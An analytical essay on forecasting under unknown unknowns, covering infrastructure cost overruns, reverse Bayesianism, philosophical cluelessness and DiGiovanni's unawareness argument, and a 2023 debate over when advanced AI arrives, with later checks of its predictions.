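In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman agreed that planners overlook difficulties but argued that they also underestimate their ability to solve them. If they foresaw all the difficulties, they would never start. Once they have started, they have to find solutions, and the project often turns out as well as they had hoped or better. Hirschman called this the "hiding hand", because it hides the difficulties from people who can overcome them. He had studied 11 development projects, but he thought the pattern was typical.

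Hirschman was therefore making a claim about the net direction of two kinds of surprise. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) tested this claim in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* with data on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecast by a larger percentage than costs exceed theirs. They measured benefits by a project's output or use in its first year, such as the traffic on a road.

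Only 327 of the projects had figures for both costs and benefits, and just 22% of these fitted Hirschman's pattern. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark did, costing 45% more than planned but bringing 90% more benefits. On average, however, costs across all 327 were 53% above the estimate and benefits were 11% below it. If planners expect a project to return $1.50 for every dollar spent, and its costs and benefits miss their forecasts by these averages, it will return only about 87 cents per dollar.

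The 22% is less informative than the averages because of how Flyvbjerg and Sunstein sorted the projects. They count a road that costs 2% more than planned and carries 1% more traffic as evidence against Hirschman, although little went wrong. They also count a project that costs 20% less than planned and brings 10% fewer benefits as evidence for him, although nobody had to overcome an unexpected cost.

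Another objection is that creative solutions may take more than a year to pay off. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein reply that projects with disappointing use in the first year tend to disappoint later too. Their reply is fair for traffic or electricity, but it doesn't cover skills that workers gain or industries that grow up around a project. They also admit that Hirschman might have said he was describing a mechanism, not proposing a hypothesis to be tested. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) answers several published critics and agrees that the hiding hand exists. He maintains that it isn't typical, and that planners who want to know what usually happens should expect high costs and low benefits.

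The test gives good grounds to reject the hiding hand as a rule for infrastructure, at least for costs and direct use, but it doesn't show what happens in other fields. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein note that small studies of US regulations found errors in both directions and no systematic bias in the forecast net benefits. Companies facing a new rule sometimes invent a cheaper way to comply that regulators could not have anticipated.

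### Why errors lean one way

An error in a consistent direction may have nothing to do with unknown unknowns. A promoter who deliberately leaves out a cost knows about it, even if the people reading her estimate don't. In 2002, Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying best explained low cost estimates. They argued that honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates and become smaller with experience, whereas promoters have a lasting reason to make their projects look cheap. They cited interviews in which American transit planners told the planning scholar Martin Wachs that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. But Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

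By 2021, Flyvbjerg and Bester were giving more weight to optimism as an explanation. They describe the head of an infrastructure company who blamed a railway's overrun on delays, unexpected geology and rising prices. They told him that these were all familiar risks and that he had no good reason to assume they would be mild. If they were right, the risks were known unknowns with badly chosen values. Deliberate deception is also unlikely to explain why the students finished their theses late.

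Even honest and unbiased estimates can produce overruns if people choose projects by their estimated cost. Suppose that a tunnel will really cost $100 million and that an estimate is equally likely to be $80 million, $100 million or $120 million. The estimates are right on average. But if the government builds only when the estimate is $100 million or less, the average estimate for the tunnels it builds is $90 million, and they cost 11% more than that. Flyvbjerg and Bester admit that this selection may affect their data and is hard to correct for, because a tunnel that was never built has no final cost. The 2002 argument that a one-sided error is a sign of dishonesty does not account for this possibility.

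The way people forecast can also push errors in one direction, and this explanation involves unknown unknowns most directly. Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, and found that they mostly imagined how they would do the work. Such a plan includes only the steps they have thought of, and any step they missed will take extra time. The bias went away when people connected the prediction with past experience, presumably because earlier tasks had also included steps they didn't foresee.

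Extending a cost trend works differently because the trend already reflects discoveries that nobody had predicted. A forecaster who extends it assumes that more will come at the same rate. She may still miss whatever could end the trend, just as forecasters could have missed what ended the growth of nuclear power. The solar modellers added limits to guard against this, which pushed their projections too far the other way.

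### Choosing which record to trust

The reason past estimates were wrong matters when a forecaster wants to correct someone else's estimate. If railway promoters understate costs to win approval, their record is a good guide to the next promoter's estimate but a poor guide to an estimate by an auditor who gains nothing from a low figure. If promoters understate costs because people plan only for the steps they can think of, the auditor's estimate may be too low as well.

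A new event also belongs to several reference classes. Suppose a company plans to build small nuclear reactors from identical factory-made parts and estimates that the first will cost $1 billion. Nuclear plants overrun their budgets by 120% on average, which would bring the cost to $2.2 billion. In a 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found an average overrun of only 12% for "modular natives", which are things built by repeating one basic unit, such as a solar cell. With that overrun, the first reactor would cost $1.12 billion.

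For later reactors, the choice of reference class affects even whether the forecaster expects them to cost more or less than the first. If costs fell by 20% with every doubling, as they have for solar panels, the 64th reactor would cost about a quarter as much as the first. If the company repeated the history of nuclear power, the 64th would cost more than the first. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether the reactor is more like other reactors or more like other factory products, and she can't determine that from a list of past overruns.

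People can also define a class to suit the results. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors ranked their 23 project types by average overrun, noticed that those with small overruns looked modular, and then classified the four with the smallest overruns as modular natives. They may be right that modularity reduces overruns, but they can't test the idea independently with the same data they used to help choose the group. They say other researchers should repeat the test with new data.

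According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), the outside view helps most with projects that an organization has never attempted, but choosing a reference class is harder when precedents are scarce. These statements are compatible if the project is new only to the people planning it. A city building its first subway can learn from dozens of other cities. If nobody has built anything similar, the planners need the outside view just as much but have far less to base it on.

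Past errors also stop being a guide to the next one once forecasters have corrected for them. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) explains that British guidance requires planners to raise their cost estimates by amounts based on reference class forecasts. Suppose planners have already added 40% to a $1 billion estimate, giving $1.4 billion. A reader who adds another 40% because such projects usually overrun by that much will count the overrun twice and arrive at $1.96 billion. She has to find out what the estimate already includes before she says that unknown unknowns will raise the cost.

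But knowing about a bias doesn't always remove it. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, still says that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions. Olympic cost overruns are another example. In the data from *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time* (2026), the ten Games listed from 1968 to 1998 overran by an average of 230%, and the seven from 2000 to 2012 by 48%. A forecaster might have concluded that organizers had learned to budget, but the next five Games averaged 184%.

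## Whether unforeseen consequences cancel out

Nobody ever finds out the total consequences of an act. They go on for centuries, and nobody foresees most of them. Someone who wants to do good has to decide how to treat the unforeseen ones. She may think that they make an act better or worse on balance, or that they cancel out. She may also conclude that she has no justified view on whether the act's total consequences are better or worse than those of an alternative, a situation philosophers call cluelessness.

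Economists have modelled how a rational person could allow for consequences that nobody has conceived of. Their models can include an assumption that these consequences will be good or bad on balance, but they don't establish which.

### When a new possibility appears

People can use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs when they learn that a possibility they had listed is true or false, but not when they first think of a new possibility. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for the second case, which they called "reverse Bayesianism". Under this rule, people move some probability from the old possibilities to the new one, but the probabilities of the old possibilities keep the same ratios to each other.

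Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 60% chance of having an infection and a 40% chance of having an allergy. She then reads about a third condition that fits his symptoms and gives it a 20% chance. She splits the remaining 80% in the same 3-to-2 ratio, so infection falls to 48% and allergy to 32%. If a test later rules out the third condition, Bayes' rule returns her to 60% and 40%, which is why this method is called reverse Bayesianism.

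Karni and Vierø start from a list of acts and a list of consequences. A state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give 2², or 4, states. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are 3², or 9. The rule follows from axioms about her choices. Roughly, the most important axiom is that the discovery doesn't change her preferences between bets that differ only in the old states.

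The rule doesn't say how much probability the new possibility should get, or whether it is good news. Suppose a treatment is worth 10 if the patient has an infection and −5 if he has an allergy. Its expected value was 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or 4. If it is worth x to a patient with the third condition, its expected value is now:

0.48 × 10 − 0.32 × 5 + 0.2x = 3.2 + 0.2x

The discovery makes the treatment look worse if x is below 4 and better if x is above 4.

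Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires people to keep the old ratios, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old possibilities. Suppose the doctor favoured infection because the thermometer showed a fever, and it then occurs to her that the thermometer might be broken. This weakens the case for infection but not for allergy, so the ratio between their probabilities should change. Reverse Bayesianism is reasonable when the new possibility only adds to the list, but not when it casts doubt on the reasons for the original probabilities. A discovery that casts such doubt can reverse a decision even if the thing discovered is neither good nor bad in itself.

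### Putting a value on the unknown

Reverse Bayesianism applies after a discovery. In 2017 Karni and Vierø published a model of a person who expects to discover consequences she can't yet imagine. Her list of consequences ends with "none of the above". This catch-all has not only a probability but also a utility, a measure of how good or bad she takes it to be.

Both numbers come from her choices. Take a chemist who can run an experiment whose known consequences are worth 10 on average. She is indifferent between a bet that the experiment will have an unlisted consequence and a bet with a known 20% chance of winning, so her probability for the unknown is 20%. She would also just be willing to give up the experiment for a guaranteed 6. If u is the utility she gives the unknown, then:

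0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × u = 6

This makes u equal to −10. A colleague who agrees about the 20% but would need at least 12 to give up the experiment must have a u of +20. Both satisfy the axioms, even though the chemist dreads the unknown and her colleague looks forward to it.

So the requirements of rational choice don't determine whether unconceived consequences count for or against an act. The model measures a person's attitude to them, not whether that attitude is well founded. People normally base a utility on what an outcome would be like, but the chemist can't do that for an outcome she hasn't conceived of. If her utility of −10 is well founded, it has to rest on something like the record of similar experiments.

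### Precaution when surprises have been bad

In standard logical models of awareness, a person can't believe that there is something she is unaware of. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that she can infer it by induction, because she has overlooked things before and can see other people overlooking things that she knows. They add that if past surprises in some setting have been mostly unfavourable, she also has a reason to take precautions by avoiding acts that leave her open to more of them.

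Suppose a regulator is choosing between a new pesticide, whose known effects are worth 10, and a familiar one worth 7. Of 20 earlier pesticides, 4 turned out to have an unforeseen effect worth −30. If the new pesticide is like those 20, its unforeseen effects are worth −6 on average. That reduces its expected value to 4, so the regulator should keep the familiar one.

But the number of bad surprises isn't enough to justify precaution. If the 4 bad effects had been worth only −10 each, the new pesticide would still be worth 8. If instead one of the other 16 pesticides had led to a discovery worth 200, unforeseen effects would have been worth +4 on average, although four out of five surprises were bad. A cautious regulator would also never see some good surprises, because a pesticide she bans can't lead to discoveries.

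The case for precaution also depends on the assumption that the new act is more exposed to surprises than the alternative. This is plausible when the alternative is a pesticide that farmers have used for forty years, because most of its side effects have had time to appear. It is less plausible when the alternative is to do nothing about a changing situation, because inaction can have unforeseen consequences too.

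### Effects that last for centuries

No comparable record exists for effects that last for centuries. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman gave the example of a bandit in what is now southern Germany who spares a pregnant woman around 100 BC. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman used cases like this against consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. He argued that if the consequences people can foresee are a tiny part of the total, people can learn very little from them about which acts are right.

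Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that even trivial acts have lasting effects, because they change who is born. She is replying to the philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart, who suggested that distant effects may fade away like ripples on a pond. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road slightly delays other people on their way home. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will probably change which sperm fertilizes the egg. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of helping the old lady, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

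Unforeseen effects usually do not cancel out completely. Suppose an act has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, independently of the others. Most of them cancel, but the total will be about 80 away from zero on average, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. If the foreseen benefit is 10, the act will turn out better than doing nothing only about 54% of the time.

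Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident about which of two acts will have the better consequences, but she argues that people can still choose by expected value. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a good future and walking past leads to a bad one, there is another story with the two futures swapped. If there is no reason to favour either story, they should have equal probability. When the good future is better than the bad one by D, the pair contributes ½ × D − ½ × D, or zero. The expected value of the act with 10,000 unforeseen effects is therefore 10, even though its actual value will usually be far from 10.

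This reply relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman objects that the principle is false, and it does lead to contradictions when applied without restriction. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know only that each book has a single colour. The principle gives red a 50% chance if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 10% if we divide them into ten colours, including red.

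Greaves thinks the principle is much less of a problem in cases like the old lady's. It would be arbitrary to be 90% confident that helping her leads to the better child being born. I find this convincing because the two stories differ only in which act leads to which future, so they form a natural pair, unlike "red" and "not red". The bandit also had no reason to think that sparing the woman was more likely to produce a tyrant than to prevent one.

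### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple" and contrasts them with "complex" cluelessness. In a complex case, there are reasons to think the less foreseeable consequences of one act will tend to be better, reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. For example, saving children from malaria may change the size of the population for generations. A larger population could produce more inventions but also put more pressure on land and water. These are two different mechanisms, rather than the same story with the two acts' outcomes swapped, so they need not be equally strong. Greaves says that indifference can't settle such cases.

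An invented example shows how much depends on this. An act has a foreseen benefit of 10 and an unforeseen effect that could be anything from −100 to +100. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the effect is either −100 or +100, and let p be the probability that it is +100. The expected value of the act is then:

10 + 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 90

| Value of p | Expected value | Verdict compared with zero |
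|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | +10 | Better |
| Anywhere from 46% to 60% | +2 to +30 | Better |
| Anywhere from 40% to 60% | −10 to +30 | None |
| Anywhere from 0% to 100% | −90 to +110 | None |

The act has a positive expected value whenever p is above 45%. Someone with a symmetric prior, which gives the good and bad effects equal initial probabilities, calculates an expected value of +10, so the unforeseen effect does not affect her decision. Someone with an imprecise probability of 40% to 60% gets no verdict under maximality, a common rule that ranks one act above another only if every probability in the range supports that ranking. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2019) that a permissive rule for deep uncertainty conflicts with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, people who try to find and take the actions that do the most good.

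Having no verdict is different from being indifferent. A person who puts p at exactly 45% is indifferent, so raising the foreseen benefit from 10 to 11 would be enough to put her in favor. A person whose range for p is 40% to 60% would still have no verdict if the foreseen benefit rose to 15, because the expected value would then lie between −5 and +35.

### The unawareness argument

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni thinks that people who want to do good impartially, counting everyone affected now and in the future, are in this second position all the time. DiGiovanni (2025), in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, set out the argument in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. A year later he restated it as three premises in a summary, *Cluelessness* (2026):

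1. The normative premise concerns what would justify preferring act A to act B for the sake of its total consequences. It isn't enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb. One has to expect that an idealized version of oneself, who could weigh up all the possible consequences of both acts, would give A the higher expected value.
2. The conceptual premise is that someone whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no grounds for expecting this idealized self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. She shouldn't give the acts precise expected values, and she shouldn't always force herself to make a best guess either.
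3. The empirical premise is that people's understanding really is that coarse for every pair of acts, at least because of unawareness.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial altruistic grounds. DiGiovanni says that people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

DiGiovanni uses "coarse" to mean that people think in broad categories that contain very different outcomes. Someone rolling a die can't predict exactly where on the table it will stop, but this doesn't matter if she cares only about which face is up. But an impartial altruist cares about the welfare of every being who will ever live. A category such as "AI takes control from humans" covers futures in which that welfare differs enormously, and she can't average over them because she hasn't imagined most of them. Her list of possibilities is therefore incomplete,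 and the ones on it are too vague for her to give them a precise value.

DiGiovanni rejects cancellation because of the first problem. Suppose an altruist treats the unlisted consequences of a campaign as balanced, then thinks of a new way the campaign could backfire. This should change her view of what else she might be missing, and her new view is unlikely to be exactly balanced.

This alone doesn't refute cancellation. By the law of iterated expectations, the altruist's view can be balanced today even if every possible discovery would upset the balance, provided that the possible changes average to zero. DiGiovanni therefore also needs his further claim that nobody can pin down how likely the favourable and unfavourable discoveries are, and that treating them as equally likely adds a precision the evidence doesn't support.

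One source of this uncertainty is that people don't discover possibilities at random. They may, for example, be more likely to think of the ones they find interesting. This could make the possibilities they consider unrepresentative, but it isn't obvious whether this bias favours or counts against a given act.

In July 2026, a participant in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread with DiGiovanni, asked about a case close to Ellsberg's urn. An urn contains coins with a black side and a grey side, and for every coin biased towards grey, there is one equally biased towards black. If someone draws a coin at random and tosses it, the chance of grey should be exactly 50%, even though nobody knows how biased the coin is. DiGiovanni agrees but denies that unlisted consequences are like this, because a person can have general reasons to think those consequences are not symmetric without being able to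 name any of them.

The participant then asked how far such general reasons could tilt the balance, which I think is the most useful form of the question. In the example with effects of ±100, an altruist only needs to rule out values of p below 45% to conclude that the action is good in expectation. She can do that if biases in how people discover possibilities could shift p from 50% by at most 3 percentage points, but not if they could shift it by 10. With a foreseen benefit of 1 instead of 10, she would have to rule out everything below 49.5%. DiGiovanni's conclusion therefore requires the uncertainty to be large compared with the foreseen benefit, as well as hard to measure.

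### Past discoveries that reversed the sign

DiGiovanni supports the empirical premise partly with cases in which a new consideration made a good-looking plan look harmful, or the reverse:

- People warned early on that advanced AI could be catastrophic. This seemed clearly good, but the warnings may have encouraged some of their audience to found AI companies.
- Persuading people to eat less beef seems good for animals. But if they eat chicken instead, many more animals suffer, since one cow provides as much meat as well over a hundred chickens.
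- Faster technological progress has been good for people in the past. It looks worse if its main effect now is to leave less time to make AI safe.

He also cites an example from Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering the value of speeding up science. By induction, today's altruists are probably missing something just as important.

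In the *AMA* thread, a long-standing member of the effective altruism community doubted that the recent cases show unawareness, arguing that people knew about these risks but misjudged their size. Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger of drawing attention to a risk. The participant remembered hearing in 2015 that a prominent AI safety organization was doing harm in this way, and thought he had read about the problem of small animals in a 2007 post. He added that effective altruists used to expect major new considerations but now mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016.

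DiGiovanni answered that knowing vaguely that a plan could backfire is still a form of unawareness. He suggested that people gave the risk too little weight because they hadn't thought through the specific ways it could happen. This is plausible for the AI companies, but it makes the claim harder to test, since almost anyone who misjudges a risk has failed to imagine some detail of it. Under the earlier distinction between known and unknown unknowns, most of these cases would count as known unknowns.

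Another participant thought that a young movement's record mattered less than older history. A much better example of an unconceived consequence is the discovery of gunpowder by alchemists trying to make a medicine for eternal life, who could hardly have imagined modern warfare. But as the first participant pointed out, research on how long historical events keep their influence tends to find weaker effects than such stories suggest.

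Like the lists of surprises in previous sections, DiGiovanni's record gives examples of plans that changed sign but no count of the plans that didn't. Suppose he had counted them and found that each major discovery reverses a plan's sign 30% of the time. Today's verdict would then have a 70% chance of being right after one more discovery, 53% after three independent discoveries, and barely above 50% after five.

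This arithmetic gives some support to both sides. If several major discoveries lie ahead, an altruist should have very little confidence in her current view. But as long as each discovery has less than a 50% chance of reversing the sign, the chance that she is right never falls below 50%. The record would then be a reason for near-indifference rather than for having no view. DiGiovanni's conclusion also requires either that nobody knows the rate of reversals well enough to say it is below 50%, or that the sizes of the effects could change the answer.

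### Acting on a best guess

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. Several entrants defended acting on a best guess, pointing out that unawareness affects every decision. Someone who eats a sandwich can't list all the ways it might harm her. If she can still reasonably eat it, they argued, an altruist can reasonably act too. They also compared a best guess to a mathematician's sense that a conjecture is true, which is often reliable before anyone can prove it.

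DiGiovanni replies that the sandwich is different because people understand how sandwiches affect them and have eaten thousands without a disaster. Neither is true of attempts to improve the whole future. The mathematician's intuition is different too, because other people later prove or disprove many conjectures, whereas nobody has ever checked an intuition about an act's total consequences.

Political forecasters gave the defenders a better example. The best of them predict elections and wars more accurately than chance, even though they can't list everything that could happen. One entrant argued that predictability declines from dice to geopolitics to the far future, with no point at which forecasting suddenly becomes impossible. There is also no direct evidence that forecasters who did well up to 2025 will do well in 2027, but people reasonably expect them to.

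DiGiovanni answers that political forecasts depend on fairly familiar human behaviour, while the value of the far future may depend on things such as the values of superintelligent machines. I think the evidence does differ, because forecasters have often extrapolated from one year to the next and checked the results, but no one has checked an extrapolation from next year's elections to the next million years. This justifies much less confidence in a best guess about the far future, but it doesn't show that the guess has no value.

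Gregory Lewis had already argued that intuitions need only be slightly better than chance to favour one act over another. DiGiovanni responds in the 2026 summary that this weak evidence has to be weighed against other evidence, including possible biases in those intuitions, and that the weighing is again ambiguous. His example is an open letter in favour of pausing AI development. He thinks that if someone knows about 34,000 people have signed and still has no idea whether a pause would help, another 6,000 signatures shouldn't give her a view. The entrant who discussed this case disagreed, saying he would learn something if the number grew faster than expected.

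Both reactions are consistent. Someone with a single probability must change it in response to relevant evidence, while someone with a wide range of probabilities can shift the whole range slightly and still reach no verdict. The disagreement over unawareness therefore depends partly on the older disagreement between Ellsberg and the Bayesians.

A simpler response is to ignore the problem and follow one's best guess. An altruist loses nothing by doing this if the argument is correct, since no act is then better than any other, and she is right to do it if the argument is wrong. *A case for ignoring unawareness*, another entry, calls this a very natural reaction but finds DiGiovanni's answer partly convincing. The answer is that other reasons should decide when impartial altruism gives no guidance. Suppose an altruist plans to mislead voters because she expects this to benefit future generations.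 If she can't justify that expectation, she has nothing to weigh against the ordinary reasons for telling the truth, so it matters whether the argument is correct.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a question can be very hard without being hopeless. People are clueless in the philosophical sense only if they could not form any reasonable judgment however carefully they investigated, and it seems premature to accept that they are. DiGiovanni's claim is a little weaker than that. He said in the *AMA* thread that enough information and theory could in principle end people's cluelessness, though he thinks the amount needed is very large. The objection is still a good one against anyone who treats the present state of knowledge as permanent.

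### How coarse is too coarse?

One entrant used a series of cases to look for a line between the easy case of a sandwich and the hopeless case of the whole future. The first is a button that is certain to wipe out humanity, and almost everyone who thinks extinction would be bad can say that nobody should press it. The next is stopping a hostile superintelligent AI that is very likely to kill everyone. This has a small chance of backfiring, because if people survived the attack, they might become better at preventing later ones, just as putting out small fires can leave a forest more vulnerable to a large one. Later cases, such as persuading the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously, are increasingly realistic and increasingly doubtful.

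The first cases show that the conclusion can't hold for every imaginable choice, and the entrant doesn't think DiGiovanni meant it to. It is harder to explain why people should lose their grounds for a preference before they reach any choice they really face. The entrant suspects that they do, but can't say where it happens.

DiGiovanni's test is whether a comparison depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the missing details. In the example with effects of ±100, an act fails the test if some reasonable values of p are below 45% and others are above it. The test is clear once someone has specified the reasonable values, but specifying them is hard. One person may consider anything from 40% to 60% reasonable, while another may rule out values below 46%. The act then fails the test for the first person and passes it for the second.

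The lack of a sharp line between hopeless choices and the rest isn't fatal to DiGiovanni's view, since some men are bald even though no exact number of hairs marks where baldness begins. But a critic doesn't need a sharp line either, and can accept that some choices are hopeless without accepting that all real ones are. A blurred line makes a claim about every pair of acts harder to defend than a claim about most of them.

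### The result of the competition

Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, announced the winners on 29 August. There were 76 essays. First prize went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who accepted a range of probabilities and argued that it still rules out some acts. His argument uses mixed actions, in which a person chooses at random between two acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an altruist takes two sets of probabilities seriously:

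| Choice | Expected value on the first set | Expected value on the second set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Neither A nor B is better than C on both sets of probabilities, so maximality does not rank either of them against C. But the coin toss is better than C on both. If the altruist should prefer whatever is better on every set, she is justified in preferring the coin toss to C, so she can justify at least one preference.

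This is a neat reply to the conclusion as DiGiovanni states it, but it doesn't help her choose between A and B. According to Aldred and Tremlett, one judge objected that being the best act on only one set of probabilities is weak support, since the act may look terrible on another. The judge also doubted that people can tell in practice which acts the argument rules out.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of preference. One of his measures divides the distance between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. An act worth between −10 and +30 has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 20, so against an alternative worth exactly zero it scores 10/20, or 0.5. An act worth between −29 and +31 scores only 1/30. Under maximality, neither act is better than zero, and removing a few extreme probabilities could suddenly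 change that, whereas Vinding's score changes gradually. But using the midpoint gives both ends of the range equal weight, which brings back the symmetry assumption that DiGiovanni rejects. One judge also thought the ends of the ranges were too vague to produce a usable score.

The other second prize went to a pseudonymous essay by "Impartial Partially" that defended a version of "bracketing", or basing decisions only on the consequences one isn't clueless about. This version first asks how an act affects each person, then sets aside everyone for whom the answer is unclear. If the act is better for at least one of the remaining people and worse for none of them, that is a reason to choose it. One judge found this attractive but doubted that it would give much guidance, because a donation to prevent malaria, for example, seems likely to be good for some people in the far future and bad for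 others.

The judges said their minds had "not been significantly changed" and did not award a further prize of up to $50,000 reserved for an exceptional entry. This is weak evidence that the argument held up, since the three judges were DiGiovanni himself; Mogensen, who had written *Maximal Cluelessness*; and Jesse Clifton, first author of one of the background posts in DiGiovanni's series.

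## Unknown unknowns in forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do roughly all the cognitive work people do. People can check forecasts of when it will arrive by seeing whether the date passes without it, whereas nobody will ever learn the total consequences of an act. Most of the forecast dates are still in the future. Forecasters choose these dates partly by extending trends in computing power and partly by imagining the steps by which AI might take over people's work. Because they use both methods, the forecasting records for solar power and railways don't settle whether their dates will be too early or too late.

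### Three forecasters and what they might be missing

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka asked three people when AI systems could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of the research organisation Epoch gave 40. They debated the difference in writing for three hours, and Habryka, Cotra and colleagues published the exchange as *AI Timelines*.

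Erdil started from models that predict AI progress from the growth of the computing power used in training. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would say one of them, by the researcher Tom Davidson, had captured all or most of what mattered. In that case he would more or less agree with Cotra, but otherwise he expected a much longer wait. He thought it quite plausible that all three forecasters were missing something important, even though any particular factor they could name was unlikely to be it.

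In the earlier notation, Erdil's w is 50%. Suppose the computing-power model gives an 80% chance of reaching the milestone within 40 years. For his overall chance to be 50%, his chance if the model is wrong, q, must be 20%, since 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. His long median therefore depends on a low q as well as a high w.

He offered one of his own mistakes as evidence. He had once accepted an upper limit on the computing power needed for AGI, based on how much computation evolution had used. He later noticed that the limit didn't correct for the fact that observers exist only where evolution succeeded, though the correction turned out to make almost no difference. The example shows that he can overlook things, but it doesn't show whether the things he overlooks cause delay.

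For q, Erdil saw no clear path to AGI other than growth in computing power. Without that growth, he would expect AGI to take as long as any possible technology that nobody has a plan for building. But an unlisted path could also make AGI arrive sooner. Erdil acknowledged that other paths might exist, such as large advances in software, though he found them less convincing. Cotra answered that "more computing power" already covers several paths, from agents built on language models to simulating evolution, and so deserves more than half the weight.

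On Kokotajlo's four years, Cotra argued that when the question is whether something will take four years or longer, doubt on almost any point is a reason to answer "longer". Her doubts were that language models were still poor at learning new skills from a few examples, that they behaved erratically when given strange or hostile inputs, and that companies might be slow to do the tedious work of making them useful. She expected developers to get round the first two problems, but only with bigger models and more tinkering.

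Advanced AI can arrive at most four years earlier than a four-year forecast but any number of years later, so added uncertainty raises the mean arrival time. It doesn't by itself lower the chance of arrival within four years. If four years is the median, widening the distribution around it leaves that chance at 50%, as the lognormal example showed. Cotra's argument therefore also needs the claim that arrival within four years depends on many things going right. When someone asked why her argument didn't apply to twenty years too, she said there are many more examples of big, society-wide changes happening over twenty years than over four.

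Kokotajlo thought that unknown unknowns should fatten both tails. If someone's best guess is that AGI is X years away, humility should make both 2X and X/2 more likely. He made an exception for the planning fallacy, because there is evidence that people lean one way. He adjusted his own forecast similarly in December 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), keeping the model's median but raising the chances of both very early and very late arrival. He gave a 9% chance to things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance to no AGI even in 2050.

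### Adding years or multiplying them

Hofstadter's law holds that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Cotra and Erdil thought that Kokotajlo's timetable made little allowance for it. He replied that the law is basically the planning fallacy, so it applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, not to those made by extrapolating a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of a decades-long trend of steady improvement in computer chips because things take longer than expected.

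They also disagreed about the form of the correction. Kokotajlo thought that it should add about three years. He took the other two to be multiplying, and one of them confirmed it and called adding a poor method unless something about the field justifies it. The choice matters little for short forecasts and a great deal for long ones:

| First estimate | Add 3 years | Double it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 years | 4 years |
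| 10 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 20 years | 23 years | 40 years |

Adding time to a forecast makes sense if the forecaster has left out one stage of roughly known length, such as turning a finished model into a usable product. Multiplying the forecast time makes sense if every stage overruns by a similar proportion, as happened with the students' theses. Kokotajlo did both. He could easily imagine the milestone arriving in 2025, two years away, so he doubled the wait to four years and got 2027. He left his slower scenarios alone because they relied more on trends, and he found it very implausible that he should add something like 15 years to his median.

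His distinction between steps and trends is good but hard to apply to AI. A trend in computing power gives a date for AGI only after someone guesses how much computing power AGI needs, which the trend doesn't show. Kokotajlo also admitted that he had fallen for the planning fallacy when he expected at least one AI company to take the fastest route to AGI "with gusto". The companies had been slower and less convinced than he assumed.

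A commenter who had worked on civil engineering projects and consumer products said that most surprises there had been blockers. In computer chips and solar panels, surprises seemed to be evenly split or even mostly accelerants. Kokotajlo attributed the difference to how people forecast rather than to the fields themselves. The thesis experiments give this explanation some support, since students and observers made opposite errors about the same tasks.

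The structure of what is being forecast also matters. A bridge needs all its parts, whereas a faster chip needs only one of many laboratories to find an improvement. AI development has both structures, because each of several competing companies has to get through every stage, but the first to finish sets the date. The commenter's question therefore has no single answer for AI, and the answer could change if the number of leading companies fell.

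### What happened to their expectations

The three also described what they expected along the way, and several of these expectations can now be checked.

| Expectation in 2023 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: AI able to do 99% of remote jobs in 4 years (median) | Unresolved until November 2027 |
| Cotra: new tests of AI agents last 2 to 3 years | Similar tests were falling about twice as fast by early 2025 |
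| Cotra: assistants that book flights arrive before AI does hour-long coding tasks | Coding came first |
| Erdil: gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps 5 years | Happened in under 2 years |
| Erdil: an AI company earning about $30 billion a year in 10 years | Passed in about 3 years, as an annual rate |
| Erdil: AI still not economically transformative in 10 years | Unresolved until 2033 |

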